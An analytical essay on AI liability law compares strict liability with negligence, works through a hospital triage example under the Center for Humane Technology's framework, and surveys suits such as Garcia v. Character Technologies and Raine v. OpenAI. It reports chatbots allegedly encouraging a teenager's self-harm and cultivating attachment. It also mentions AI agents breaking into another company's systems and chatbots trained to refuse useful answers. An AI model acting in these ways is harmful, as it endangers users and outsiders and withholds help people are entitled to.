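A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Anthropic had more than $260 billion available after its share sale, enough to cover the $10 billion harm in the first example but not a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability for judgment-proof developers, because extra care gives them some chance of owing nothing. The costs below are calculated from one of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and chooses among three safety regimes.

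| Safety regime | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus average harm to everyone ($ million) | Developer's total under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is much better for society as a whole. A negligence rule leads to a better choice if courts would excuse a developer that adopted the advanced regime, because the developer then pays $50 million and owes nothing more. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, since moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of harm. A developer that expected courts to apply the formula would stay with the basic regime, which costs it $60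 million, rather than pay $200 million for the comprehensive one. Negligence therefore helps only if courts require less care than the formula does.

Liability can make a developer more reckless if one disaster already threatens to bankrupt it. The developer then has little left to lose from a second, so it may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil's charge for near misses would apply earlier, while the developer can still pay. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, and Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent evaluators.

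### Proof, delay and scattered harm

Victims may not know that AI was involved in harming them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. Even a victim who knows which model was responsible may be unable to show that another month of testing would have prevented the harm, because nobody can fully trace how the model produced its output.

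Ramakrishnan thinks courts can handle much of this. They judge careless employees by looking at training, supervision and accident rates, without understanding the brain, and could judge a developer in a similar way. They also require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), the court held that a jury could infer causation if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened. For obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone. This should help people injured by a chatbot whose conversations are on record. Neither this approach nor strict liability does much for the victim of the bank theft, who does not know whom to sue.

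Liability also affects how closely developers look for danger. Sharkey expects it to bring out information about risks, as lawsuits over medicines have uncovered unknown hazards and pushed manufacturers to keep monitoring their drugs. Ramakrishnan fears that it will discourage developers from investigating, because studying a risk creates evidence that they knew about it, which plaintiffs can use to seek punitive damages. Drug companies cannot avoid such evidence by declining to look, because they must run trials before selling a drug. Sharkey's comparison is therefore more convincing if liability is paired with mandatory testing, which Sharkey recommends. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm.

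Election interference or a general loss of trust may harm millions of people slightly without giving any of them a good legal claim, because courts usually require physical injury or property damage. Weil accepts this limit and gives another example, from the race between developers. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released something dangerous, no court would hold Meta responsible for OpenAI's haste. Liability can therefore make a developer pay for accidents with its own models, but not for the pressure it puts on rivals. In Gan's model, competition between companies leaves a large danger even if each company takes into account the full loss it could cause across the industry.

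Lawsuits can also take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. The dangerous period in Gan's main example lasts 18 months, so it could be over before the first verdict. Weil answers that developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature could influence them at once by announcing the rules in advance. That works for executives who believe their company will still exist to pay. For harms that take decades to appear, even a clear rule is a weak deterrent, because the people who made the decision will probably have left the company and kept what they earned.

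### Lost benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. In an invented example, a chatbot answers a million questions about medicine doses. The answers are worth $500,000 to users and earn the developer $20,000, but a few people misuse them, causing $100,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the developer loses $80,000 by answering, so it trains the chatbot to refuse, and users lose far more than the harm the refusals prevent. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a precedent. Liability probably drove some useful ones off the market, and production recovered after Congress protected manufacturers.

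Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. A general subsidy would not change the chatbot's answers, because the developer would receive it whether the chatbot answered or refused. To change them, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well. Weil's other reply is stronger. If a $5,000 filter could cut the harm to $10,000, the developer would install it and keep answering, for a profit of $5,000. Liability would then remove most of the danger and keep the benefit. The amount of benefit lost under strict liability therefore depends on how often developers can find cheap safeguards.

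A narrower rule could limit strict liability to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and leave the medicine questions under negligence. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to draw the boundary, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them. This is a real difficulty for cyberattacks, but less of one for pathogens, where most users would lose little if a model refused.

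*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from liability for customers' misuse if they are certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certification would be voluntary. The arrangement would give developers a reason to meet the certifier's standards, but less reason to prevent a misuse that the certifier has overlooked.

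### Small developers and open weights

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier has a point about legal costs, since a start-up and a large company may pay similar fees to defend a similar case, but a start-up can't pay more in damages than it owns. If two developers each create a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm, the one that can pay in full expects to lose $100 million, while a start-up with $100 million in assets expects to lose $1 million. Without an insurance requirement, strict liability can therefore give a reckless small company an advantage over a large one.

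Open-weight models weaken liability further. The original developer may be easy to identify, and Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a bioweapon. But a criminal running a private copy leaves no record with the developer, so victims may be unable to show which model was involved. According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability could encourage developers to publish their weights, because harm from a published model is harder to trace to them. Under negligence, publishing a dangerous model without a good reason would at least count against the developer in court.

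Neither rule has much effect on a developer abroad with no assets in the victim's country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is feasible and thinks open release may need direct regulation. A regulator could at least act before the developer publishes the weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

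## The Center for Humane Technology's liability framework, step by step

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but concludes that neither is enough unless regulators or independent experts also check developers' work in advance. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* is an earlier, milder attempt to combine lawsuits with duties before release. It outlines a federal law that would let people sue the developers of the riskiest AI systems for harm, and would give some protection in court to developers that tested their systems and published the results. The Center presented it in September 2024 in a podcast episode, *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*. According to the Center's *Policy in Action*, the threat of damages should make developers consider safety from the start of design,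 and the protection should reward them for concrete precautions.

Suppose a large hospital builds a triage assistant on a developer's general-purpose model. The assistant reads nurses' notes and ranks emergency room patients by urgency. A woman arrives with nausea, tiredness and pain in her jaw. She is having a heart attack, but the assistant ranks her as a minor case and she waits four hours. She survives with permanent heart damage, for which a court would award $2 million.

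No court has applied the framework, so the results at each step are inferences from its wording. Objections below without a named critic are also inferences from its wording.

### Which systems and companies it covers

The framework covers "inherently dangerous" AI systems developed or deployed in the United States. A system can qualify because of what it can do or how it is used. For abilities, the framework borrows the term "dual-use foundation model" from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied the term to broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts design biological weapons.

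A smaller model can qualify through any of six uses:

- decisions that significantly affect someone's access to health care, housing, work, credit, education, insurance or the criminal justice system
- sorting people by characteristics such as race or religion
- running critical infrastructure
- vehicles, medical devices and the safety systems of other products
- influencing elections or voters
- collecting people's biometric data from an identification system without their consent.

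The triage assistant qualifies because it helps decide how soon a patient gets care. The developer's model probably qualifies too, whatever its size, because the framework includes "reasonably foreseeable" uses and a company that sells to hospitals can foresee triage. In a note, the Center concedes that foreseeability may be hard to prove when the technology changes quickly, and suggests letting a federal agency define it.

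President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the framework now refers to a definition with no legal force. Congress could fix this by copying the old wording into a statute, but that wording might become outdated. If developers learn to get dangerous abilities out of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the abilities test would not cover them.

The framework defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. A deployer that makes material changes to a model takes on a developer's responsibilities, so the hospital would count as a developer if it retrained the model on its own patient records. In this example, the hospital has only written instructions for the model and connected it to the hospital's record system, which the framework presumably treats as deployment.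 But the assistant is also an AI system that the hospital designed and owns, so a lawyer could argue that the hospital is a developer. The distinction matters because patients can use the framework to sue developers but not deployers. The rest of the example assumes that the hospital is a deployer.

The framework does not count small businesses as deployers. It uses the Small Business Administration's size limits, which vary by industry and are measured in employees or yearly receipts. A village clinic with the same assistant would have no duties under the framework, though its patients could still sue the model's developer. Small developers are not exempt, so a start-up with ten employees that trains a medical model has the same duties as OpenAI.

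### The duty of care and the missing patient

Developers have to take reasonable care in designing their systems and in giving warnings and instructions. This includes avoiding unreasonable risks to people who use or misuse the product in foreseeable ways.

In the triase case, the nurse uses the assistant and the patient does not. The framework describes the duty as something developers owe to "business and individual consumers", so the developer could argue that it owes the patient nothing. She could answer that the liability rules apply to any "claimant" whose harm an unsafe product caused, and that they let any person sue. The Center probably intended her reading, but a statute would need to state it clearly. Otherwise the law could fail to cover the externality, which is harm to non-users such as Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into.

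The Center for Humane Technology's later *AI Legislative Guide*, written for American lawmakers, would close this gap by creating a duty to protect customers and "the public at large" from foreseeable risks.

### When a design is unreasonably unsafe

The patient has to prove, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that the product was unsafe and that this harmed her. A product can be unsafe only because of its design or its warnings.

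For design, the court looks at the moment of release. It weighs the likelihood of the harm (P) and its seriousness (L) against the burden of a safer design (B) and the usefulness the product would lose (U). In the notation of the Hand formula, the design is unreasonably unsafe if

P × L > B + U.

Suppose 400 hospitals use the model for triage, and it causes 30 serious misses a year at $2 million each. A safer design would send everyone with possible heart symptoms straight to a nurse, preventing 24 misses worth $48 million. It would cost the developer $5 million a year to run and reduce the model's usefulness by $15 million, because nurses would spend time on false alarms. The $48 million benefit exceeds the $20 million total cost, so the original design was unreasonably unsafe. If the safer design raised so many false alarms that it reduced usefulness by $60 million, the original would not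 be unreasonably unsafe, and the patient would lose on this point.

The Center's framework is close to negligence, though the Center calls it product liability. Design claims in many US courts are already similar. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces this to an influential 1998 guide for judges, which replaced strict liability for design defects with a test that weighs a product's risk against its usefulness. Under the Center's framework, a developer that adopted the safer design would owe nothing to the six patients it still missed each year. The Future of Life Institute, whose model bill uses strict liability, says that proving negligence or a defect is an "impossible burden" for victims when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies.

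Calling AI a product still has a legal effect, because it settles whether product law applies, which developers could otherwise contest for years. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at the Center for Humane Technology, says companies have argued in court and in lobbying that their models' output is speech, which would put it outside product law.

The court may also consider which safeguards are common in similar systems. In a race this could lower the standard, because a developer that skips a precaution looks less careless if all its rivals skip it too. But judges do not have to accept common industry practice as reasonable, and the comparison of costs above does not depend on it.

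### Warnings, and dangers found after release

Suppose the developer's tests before release showed that the model missed 8% of heart attacks without chest pain and 1% of those with it, but in the instructions the developer warned only that the system could make mistakes. The developer knew about the danger, nurses had no reason to suspect it, and one more sentence would have told them to check patients without chest pain themselves. The patient could win her claim over the warnings even if no better design existed. If reasonable testing could not have revealed the pattern, she would lose, because the court considers what the developer could have known at the time.

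She would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often make this easier by assuming that people would have followed an adequate warning, which is called a "heeding presumption". The developer might overcome it by showing that this hospital's nurses routinely dismissed the assistant's other warnings.

Developers also have to address dangers that a prudent company would discover after release. If nine hospitals reported similar misses within three months of release, the developer would have to act promptly. It would meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to update or recall the product, tell deployers how to avoid harm and explain the risk to users, even if those efforts failed. If the developer warned every hospital within a week and the patient's hospital ignored the message, her claim against the developer would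 probably fail, and she would need to sue the hospital for malpractice under existing law. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct it for all 400 hospitals at once, while one that has published the weights can only ask people to replace their copies.

### Testing and the AI Data Sheet

The framework also sets requirements that apply before anyone gets hurt. A developer must test its system and document the tests to a standard at least as stringent as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It must also reduce the risks "to the extent possible", consider alternatives, tell deployers about the remaining weaknesses, and publish an AI Data Sheet.

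The Center modelled the Data Sheet on the safety sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals in American workplaces. It covers the system's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The sheet becomes part of the terms and conditions, and users may rely on what it states. Developers of dual-use models must register their sheets with the Department of Commerce, which can ask a court to order a company to comply. Deployers have reporting duties too, including an impact assessment.

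In the triage case, a sheet that disclosed the 8% figure could have prevented the injury, and it would also have helped the patient's lawyers. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, from a US government agency that studied AI accountability, notes that such information can make cases easier to bring and can also help defendants who followed a defensible process.

The sheet might not reflect the real danger. NIST's framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but it sets no error rate that a triage system must stay below, so "at least as stringent" gives a court little to measure against. The developer also writes its own sheet, and the 2024 framework does not require an outsider to check it. Results can vary as widely between tests as the cheating rates did, so a developer could publish a flattering result without lying. Because outsiders struggle to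 verify developers' safety claims, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes fuller documentation based on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care.

### What the presumption changes

If a developer or deployer meets these requirements, the court presumes that it acted reasonably and upheld its duty of care. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until the other side proves otherwise. The patient's chances in court then depend on what the developer did before release.

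| What the developer did | Presumption of reasonable care | Likely result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the tests and published no Data Sheet | No | Wins if she proves that a safer design was worth its cost |
| Found the fault but gave only a general warning | No, because it did not disclose the weakness | Wins, probably with the developer's own test results |
| Found the fault and disclosed it clearly, but kept the design | Depends on what "to the extent possible" means | Loses on warnings; design claim uncertain |
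| Tested properly and could not have found the fault | Yes | Loses |

The presumption formally changes little, because it puts the burden of proof on the patient, who already has to prove that the product was unsafe. It could make a difference if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, since the presumption might prevent that inference. It could also influence jurors, and lawyers deciding whether a case is worth taking.

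The presumption may have more effect inside the company. Ramakrishnan argues that a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from ruin under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability. A presumption written into law would strengthen the lawyers' argument.

In the third row of the table, the difficult case, the developer disclosed the fault but didn't adopt a safer design that was worth its cost. A strict court would hold that the developer had not reduced the risk "to the extent possible" and would refuse the presumption, while a lenient court would accept the documents and grant it. To see how this affects incentives, suppose victims recover their losses in half of all cases without the presumption and in a fifth with it. The testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year. The safer design costs the developer the full $20 million,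 including $15 million in lost sales because the assistant becomes less useful.

| Developer's yearly cost, in $ million | Lenient court | Strict court |
|---|---|---|
| No paperwork, original design | 30 | 30 |
| No paperwork, safer design | 26 | 26 |
| Paperwork, original design | 14 | 32 |
| Paperwork, safer design | 24.4 | 24.4 |

With a strict court, the developer does best to adopt the safer design and complete the paperwork. With a lenient one, it completes the paperwork and keeps the dangerous design, which costs it $14 million. It would have chosen the safer design without any presumption, so a presumption applied leniently makes patients worse off than having none. The developer does better with the dangerous design when victims recover damages in fewer than about 42% of cases, because the safer design then saves it less than the $20 million it costs. These figures leave out government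 penalties and harm to the developer's reputation, both of which could restore the incentive to choose the safer design.

Congress could avoid the problem by stating that a developer loses the presumption if a safer design was available at reasonable cost. But the court would then have to decide the design question before granting the presumption, and the developer would gain little certainty from complying.

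Some critics of AI liability make the opposite complaint, that a presumption is too small a reward. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* objects to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination partly because companies that meet its "onerous" requirements get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Under the framework, any person or company can sue a developer for damages or a court order, but only the government can take a deployer to court. The Department of Commerce can seek an order to comply, and the Attorney General can sue over violations and ask for civil penalties. Both can also act against developers. If the hospital never carried out its impact assessment, the government could use the framework against it, but the patient could not. The Center chose this arrangement because it thinks deployers currently carry liability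 for products they cannot inspect. Its example is Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which a court penalised the user, rather than the developer, of an AI tool that had produced incorrect content.

The framework does not set the size of the penalties or require developers to carry insurance, and it has no equivalent of Weil's charge for near misses. In the triage example, victims recover about $30 million a year when the developer has no presumption. For OpenAI, which takes in $10 billion a quarter, this would be less than 0.1% of yearly revenue. It is still more than the $20 million cost of the safer design, and liability of this size can lead a developer to change a particular feature. It would hardly affect a release date if a month's delay cost $600 million, as in the earlier worked example.

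Bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter a company more than the damages. Ramakrishnan cites a book on class actions, which reports that several empirical studies found this. The effect is probably strongest for consumer chatbots. A patient injured through a hospital's triage assistant, by contrast, may never learn which company's model it used.

### Whether courts could judge the design and trace the harm

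A court could judge the triage design without understanding the model's inner workings. Experts could run 10,000 old cases through the original and the safer design, then count each one's missed emergencies and false alarms. Sharkey makes a similar argument for product liability in Lawfare, that it focuses on product defects rather than developers' often opaque practices. Comparing the designs requires the developer to have kept the version it released and to let the patient's experts use it.

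General-purpose models are harder to judge, because a change that improves triage might make the model worse for programmers or lawyers. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian legislators that liability can be useful but is difficult to apply sector by sector, since the same model can help both drug researchers and hackers. A court applying the Center's test would have to estimate how much usefulness the model would lose across all these fields. The developer would have most of the evidence and an incentive to overstate the loss.

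The hospital's records should show how the assistant ranked the patient and which version was running, but the fault could still lie in the model, the hospital's instructions or the nurse's notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, identifies this as a general problem, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and several parties share responsibility. In the hospital case, experts could change one element at a time and see whether the ranking improved. A victim of an AI-assisted bank theft has no such records, and a Data Sheet would not supply them.

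### Speed and foreign developers

The framework does not limit how quickly a company may build more capable models. Its testing duty would slow some releases, but because the duty applies to every developer in the American market, a careful company would lose fewer customers to rivals that skipped the tests. In that respect the duty resembles a common rule, but a weak one, because it sets no fixed minimum of testing. A company in a hurry could do less than its competitors and still argue that it had met NIST's standard.

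The framework also covers foreign developers whose systems are deployed in the United States, so a Chinese company that sold a triage model to an American hospital would have the same duties as OpenAI. Making it pay would be difficult if it had no American assets. A foreign company that stayed out of the American market could ignore the framework and still pressure American developers to keep up.

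The Center for Humane Technology's *Areas of Work* says that competition erodes caution, and argues that without liability little deters companies from rushing products out. The framework would address only part of this problem, because it would make careless releases more expensive without reducing the reward for arriving first, which causes much of the danger in Gan's model.

### Objections and replies

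The framework seems to have drawn little published criticism, and most of the relevant objections concern AI liability laws in general. AEI argues that singling out AI for heavier penalties will discourage people from using it and favour large companies over start-ups and nonprofits. The Center answers that a clear law helps businesses of every size, because only the richest can cope with legal uncertainty. The framework also exempts small deployers, which protects the village clinic but not a start-up that trains its own model.

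The objection about discouraging use has some force in the triage case, because the framework compares the assistant with a better-designed assistant, not with the nurses who would otherwise rank the patients. Suppose nurses working alone would miss 50 emergencies a year and the assistant misses 30. The assistant would prevent 20 injuries but still expose its developer to 30 claims. If those claims drove the assistant off the market, patients would be worse off. Patients would be best off with the safer design, which misses only six, and the framework gives the developer a reason to provide it.

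A reader commenting on the Center for Humane Technology's publication of the framework called it "already outdated". The reader objected that the framework treats AI's effects as something companies can manage through procedures, while AI is already displacing workers and criminals are using models whose safeguards they have removed. The objection about procedures overlooks the right to sue, which is more than a procedure. But the reader is right that the framework offers nothing to people who lose their jobs to AI, because a model that does their work well is not an unsafe product.

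The Center also argues that lawmakers need not choose between caution and innovation, because liability would create demand for security, auditing and monitoring tools and so encourage innovation in safety. This seems right, but it does not show that the new safety products would be worth more than any useful products that liability delayed.

The framework's influence is unclear. *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025) discussed the framework alongside 11 state bills, and the Center later praised the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill with a similar approach. Interest in liability was growing anyway, so the framework may not have prompted these bills.

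### The 2026 AI Roadmap

In April 2026 the Center for Humane Technology published the AI Roadmap, which sets out seven principles and uses liability to support one of them. In the Center's summary, companies should build AI safely and transparently, accept a duty of care to the public, and design for human well-being. AI should not automate away meaningful work or come at the expense of people's rights. Countries should agree on limits, and society should prevent a few companies or people from holding too much power over AI.

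The Roadmap proposes changes to norms, laws and product design to support these principles. Furlong explained on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast how the three reinforce each other. If people see AI as a product whose makers are responsible for it, they will demand stronger laws to protect them. Those laws then make companies design safer products, and experience with those products changes what people expect. In the triage case, a hospital that has come to expect clear warnings about a model's blind spots might refuse to buy a model without them.

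This process may be too slow for the most dangerous systems. Harris said on the same podcast that he and Raskin were discussing a tobacco-style trial for social media in 2013, and that it took 13 years to happen. Gan's takeoff period would end well before a process that slow was finished. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, expects faster progress this time because people have recognised the harms of AI much sooner than they recognised those of social media.

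The Center for Humane Technology's later legislative guide also goes beyond the "light-touch" framework of 2024. It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent audits and certification, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. It argues that companies cannot be trusted to "grade their own homework", which the 2024 Data Sheet largely let them do. An outside auditor who found the 8% miss rate would have less reason than the developer to describe it vaguely.

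The burden of proof may change too. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page accompanying a documentary film, states that before release the burden "belongs to the builder, not the public". Under the 2024 framework, the injured patient has to prove that the model was unsafe. A law based on this newer principle could require the developer to show, before any hospital used the model, that it could recognise heart attacks that occur without chest pain. That would protect patients earlier, but somebody would have to decide how much proof was enough for a model with thousands of uses.

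The Center's proposals on jobs would change incentives for the companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Furlong suggested a tax system that favours spending on workers over replacing them, and wants leading AI companies to help fund support for displaced people. The legislative guide recommends tax breaks for businesses that keep and retrain their staff. A hospital might then have a financial reason to keep its triage nurses, who could catch some of the assistant's mistakes. These measures would have little effect on when a developer releases a model, except by reducing demand for models that replace people.

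When the podcast's hosts asked what should come first, Furlong chose clear accountability for companies and said that liability makes a lot of prescriptive regulation unnecessary. Carlton chose rights and protections for people, including workers' rights and privacy, though she also wants company accountability. The triage case suggests that Furlong's view is too optimistic, since a liability rule that rewards testing needs somebody to specify what the tests must cover.

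Carlton also answered the claim that state rules would weaken the United States against China. She said most state bills concern things like chatbots, which do nothing to help America compete. This is a good reply for rules about companion apps, but it is weaker for the 2024 framework, which covers general-purpose models that can be used for chat, programming and biology.

Only the principle of international limits deals directly with the race between countries. The Center's summary of it calls for cooperation to reduce tension and for adequate safeguards, but does not propose specific limits on how or when anyone may build AI. The legislative guide does not propose slowing development, though its readers could enact limits at least for American companies.

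## AI liability in courts and legislatures

In October 2024, a month after the Center for Humane Technology presented its framework, Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son. She had no AI liability statute to use, so her lawyers relied on ordinary product liability and negligence law. The company argued, among other things, that a chatbot is not a product. US courts are still deciding that question case by case. A bill in the US Senate would settle it in favour of plaintiffs like Garcia, as the European Union has already done.

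### Whether software counts as a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people fell critically ill after using an encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, reasoning that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. The court accepted that an aeronautical chart is a product, because pilots use it as a tool, like a compass, and suggested that software might qualify too.

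A chatbot resembles both an encyclopedia, because its answers are sentences, and a tool, because people use it to get things done. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product for strict liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

| Claim | Does the AI have to be a product? | What the claimant has to show |
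|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defect | Yes | A defect in design or warnings caused the injury |
| Negligence | No | The developer owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury |
| Deceptive or unfair trade practices | No | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly |
| Defamation | No | The AI made a false and damaging statement, and the company was at fault |

A claimant who fails to show that an AI system is a product can therefore still sue on other grounds, but loses some advantages of product law. A maker's duty to the people its product may injure is well established, while a claimant suing a service for negligence may have to persuade the court that the provider owed them a duty at all. Product law also covers companies that supplied a defective component, which is how Garcia could sue Google as well as the start-up that ran the app.

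### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters, before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company designed the bots to seem human and to keep children attached, and that it did not seriously check users' ages.

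In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of defects in its design, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions within it. Under this distinction, a complaint about a missing age check concerns design, while one about a character's remark about death probably concerns expression. A claim that the app should have ended the conversation would be harder to classify. Conway also kept Google in the case, because Garcia alleged that it had given the start-up access to its cloud infrastructure and taken a substantial part in integrating its models. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

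At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The ruling matters for its reasoning, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces to earlier decisions on social media addiction. In those decisions, judges looked at how a platform works instead of asking whether software in general can be a product.

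No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The case tracker swspeech.pages.dev records a settlement on 7 January 2026. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose founder represented Garcia, still listed the case as active six weeks later, perhaps because the parties had not finished the formalities.

### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. It relied on the rights of its users rather than any rights of the chatbot. Users are entitled to receive speech as well as produce it, the company argued, and a company facing damages for its chatbot's words will restrict what they can read. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She left the defence open for later in the case, so Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who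 Died by Suicide* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling when it describes her as having rejected it.

The free-speech defence has real support. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech, and people use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and medicine. A state that could punish a developer for unwelcome answers would have a powerful means of censorship. Critics of the defence can reply that no person chose the chatbot's particular words, and that a court can require an age check or a clearer warning without judging any idea. Even protected speech can lead to liability for defamation or fraud.

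A claim that is weak on the product question tends to be weak on the speech question too. The more a claim depends on what a chatbot said, the more it resembles the mushroom case and the stronger the speech defence becomes. Lawyers for the families therefore emphasise features such as memory, flattery and simulated affection. Congress could declare AI systems to be products, but it could not remove the speech defence, because that defence comes from the Constitution.

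### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and had encouraged and instructed him in harming himself. They claimed strict liability for defective design and missing warnings, as well as negligence.

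Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported years of suicidal thoughts before using it. OpenAI also relied on his breach of its terms of use, on clauses limiting its liability and on Section 230, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for material that other people supply. It seems to offer OpenAI little protection here, since ChatGPT composes its own replies.

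Both sides can use the 100 referrals as evidence. The referrals suggest that the safeguard worked as OpenAI intended, and they support its case that something else caused the death. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and kept responding. A jury could reasonably ask whether a safer design would have ended the conversation or alerted somebody.

Raine is still pending. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered Raine and similar suits to be coordinated in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases in that order. One judge now handles the questions they share, so a single ruling could decide for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product. By August the proceeding had only reached the appointment of lead lawyers for the claimants, according to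 MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October, and their lawyers expect them to join the proceeding.

### Other decisions and suits in 2026

Several judges let claims against developers continue during 2026, though on narrower grounds than the headlines suggest. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he refused because the parallel state cases would not resolve every claim. That reason has little to do with whether ChatGPT is a product. In July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Delaware judge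 required Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, but the suit was for defamation, which does not require a product.

Courts can also act before an injury. A woman sued OpenAI in April, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked for several weeks and to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

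The hardest cases for claimants involve victims who never used the chatbot. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument broadly, developers will be liable to their users but much less so to outsiders, who bear the externality.

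Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google over his son's suicide, alleging that the company designed its Gemini chatbot for engagement at the expense of safety (AI Law Wiki, *Gavalas v. Google LLC*). In May 2026 Google argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The argument has some merit, because no engineer can inspect an answer that doesn't exist yet. But the developer chooses how the model behaves across millions of conversations, and experts can measure that behaviour, as they could with the triage assistant.

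State governments have largely bypassed the question. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, with shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The main charge is that OpenAI deceived people by promising safety, especially to parents, while selling something harmful. Consumer laws often let a state claim a penalty for each violation. If a state with 100,000 teenage users won $5,000 for each of them (both figures invented), OpenAI would owe $500 million.

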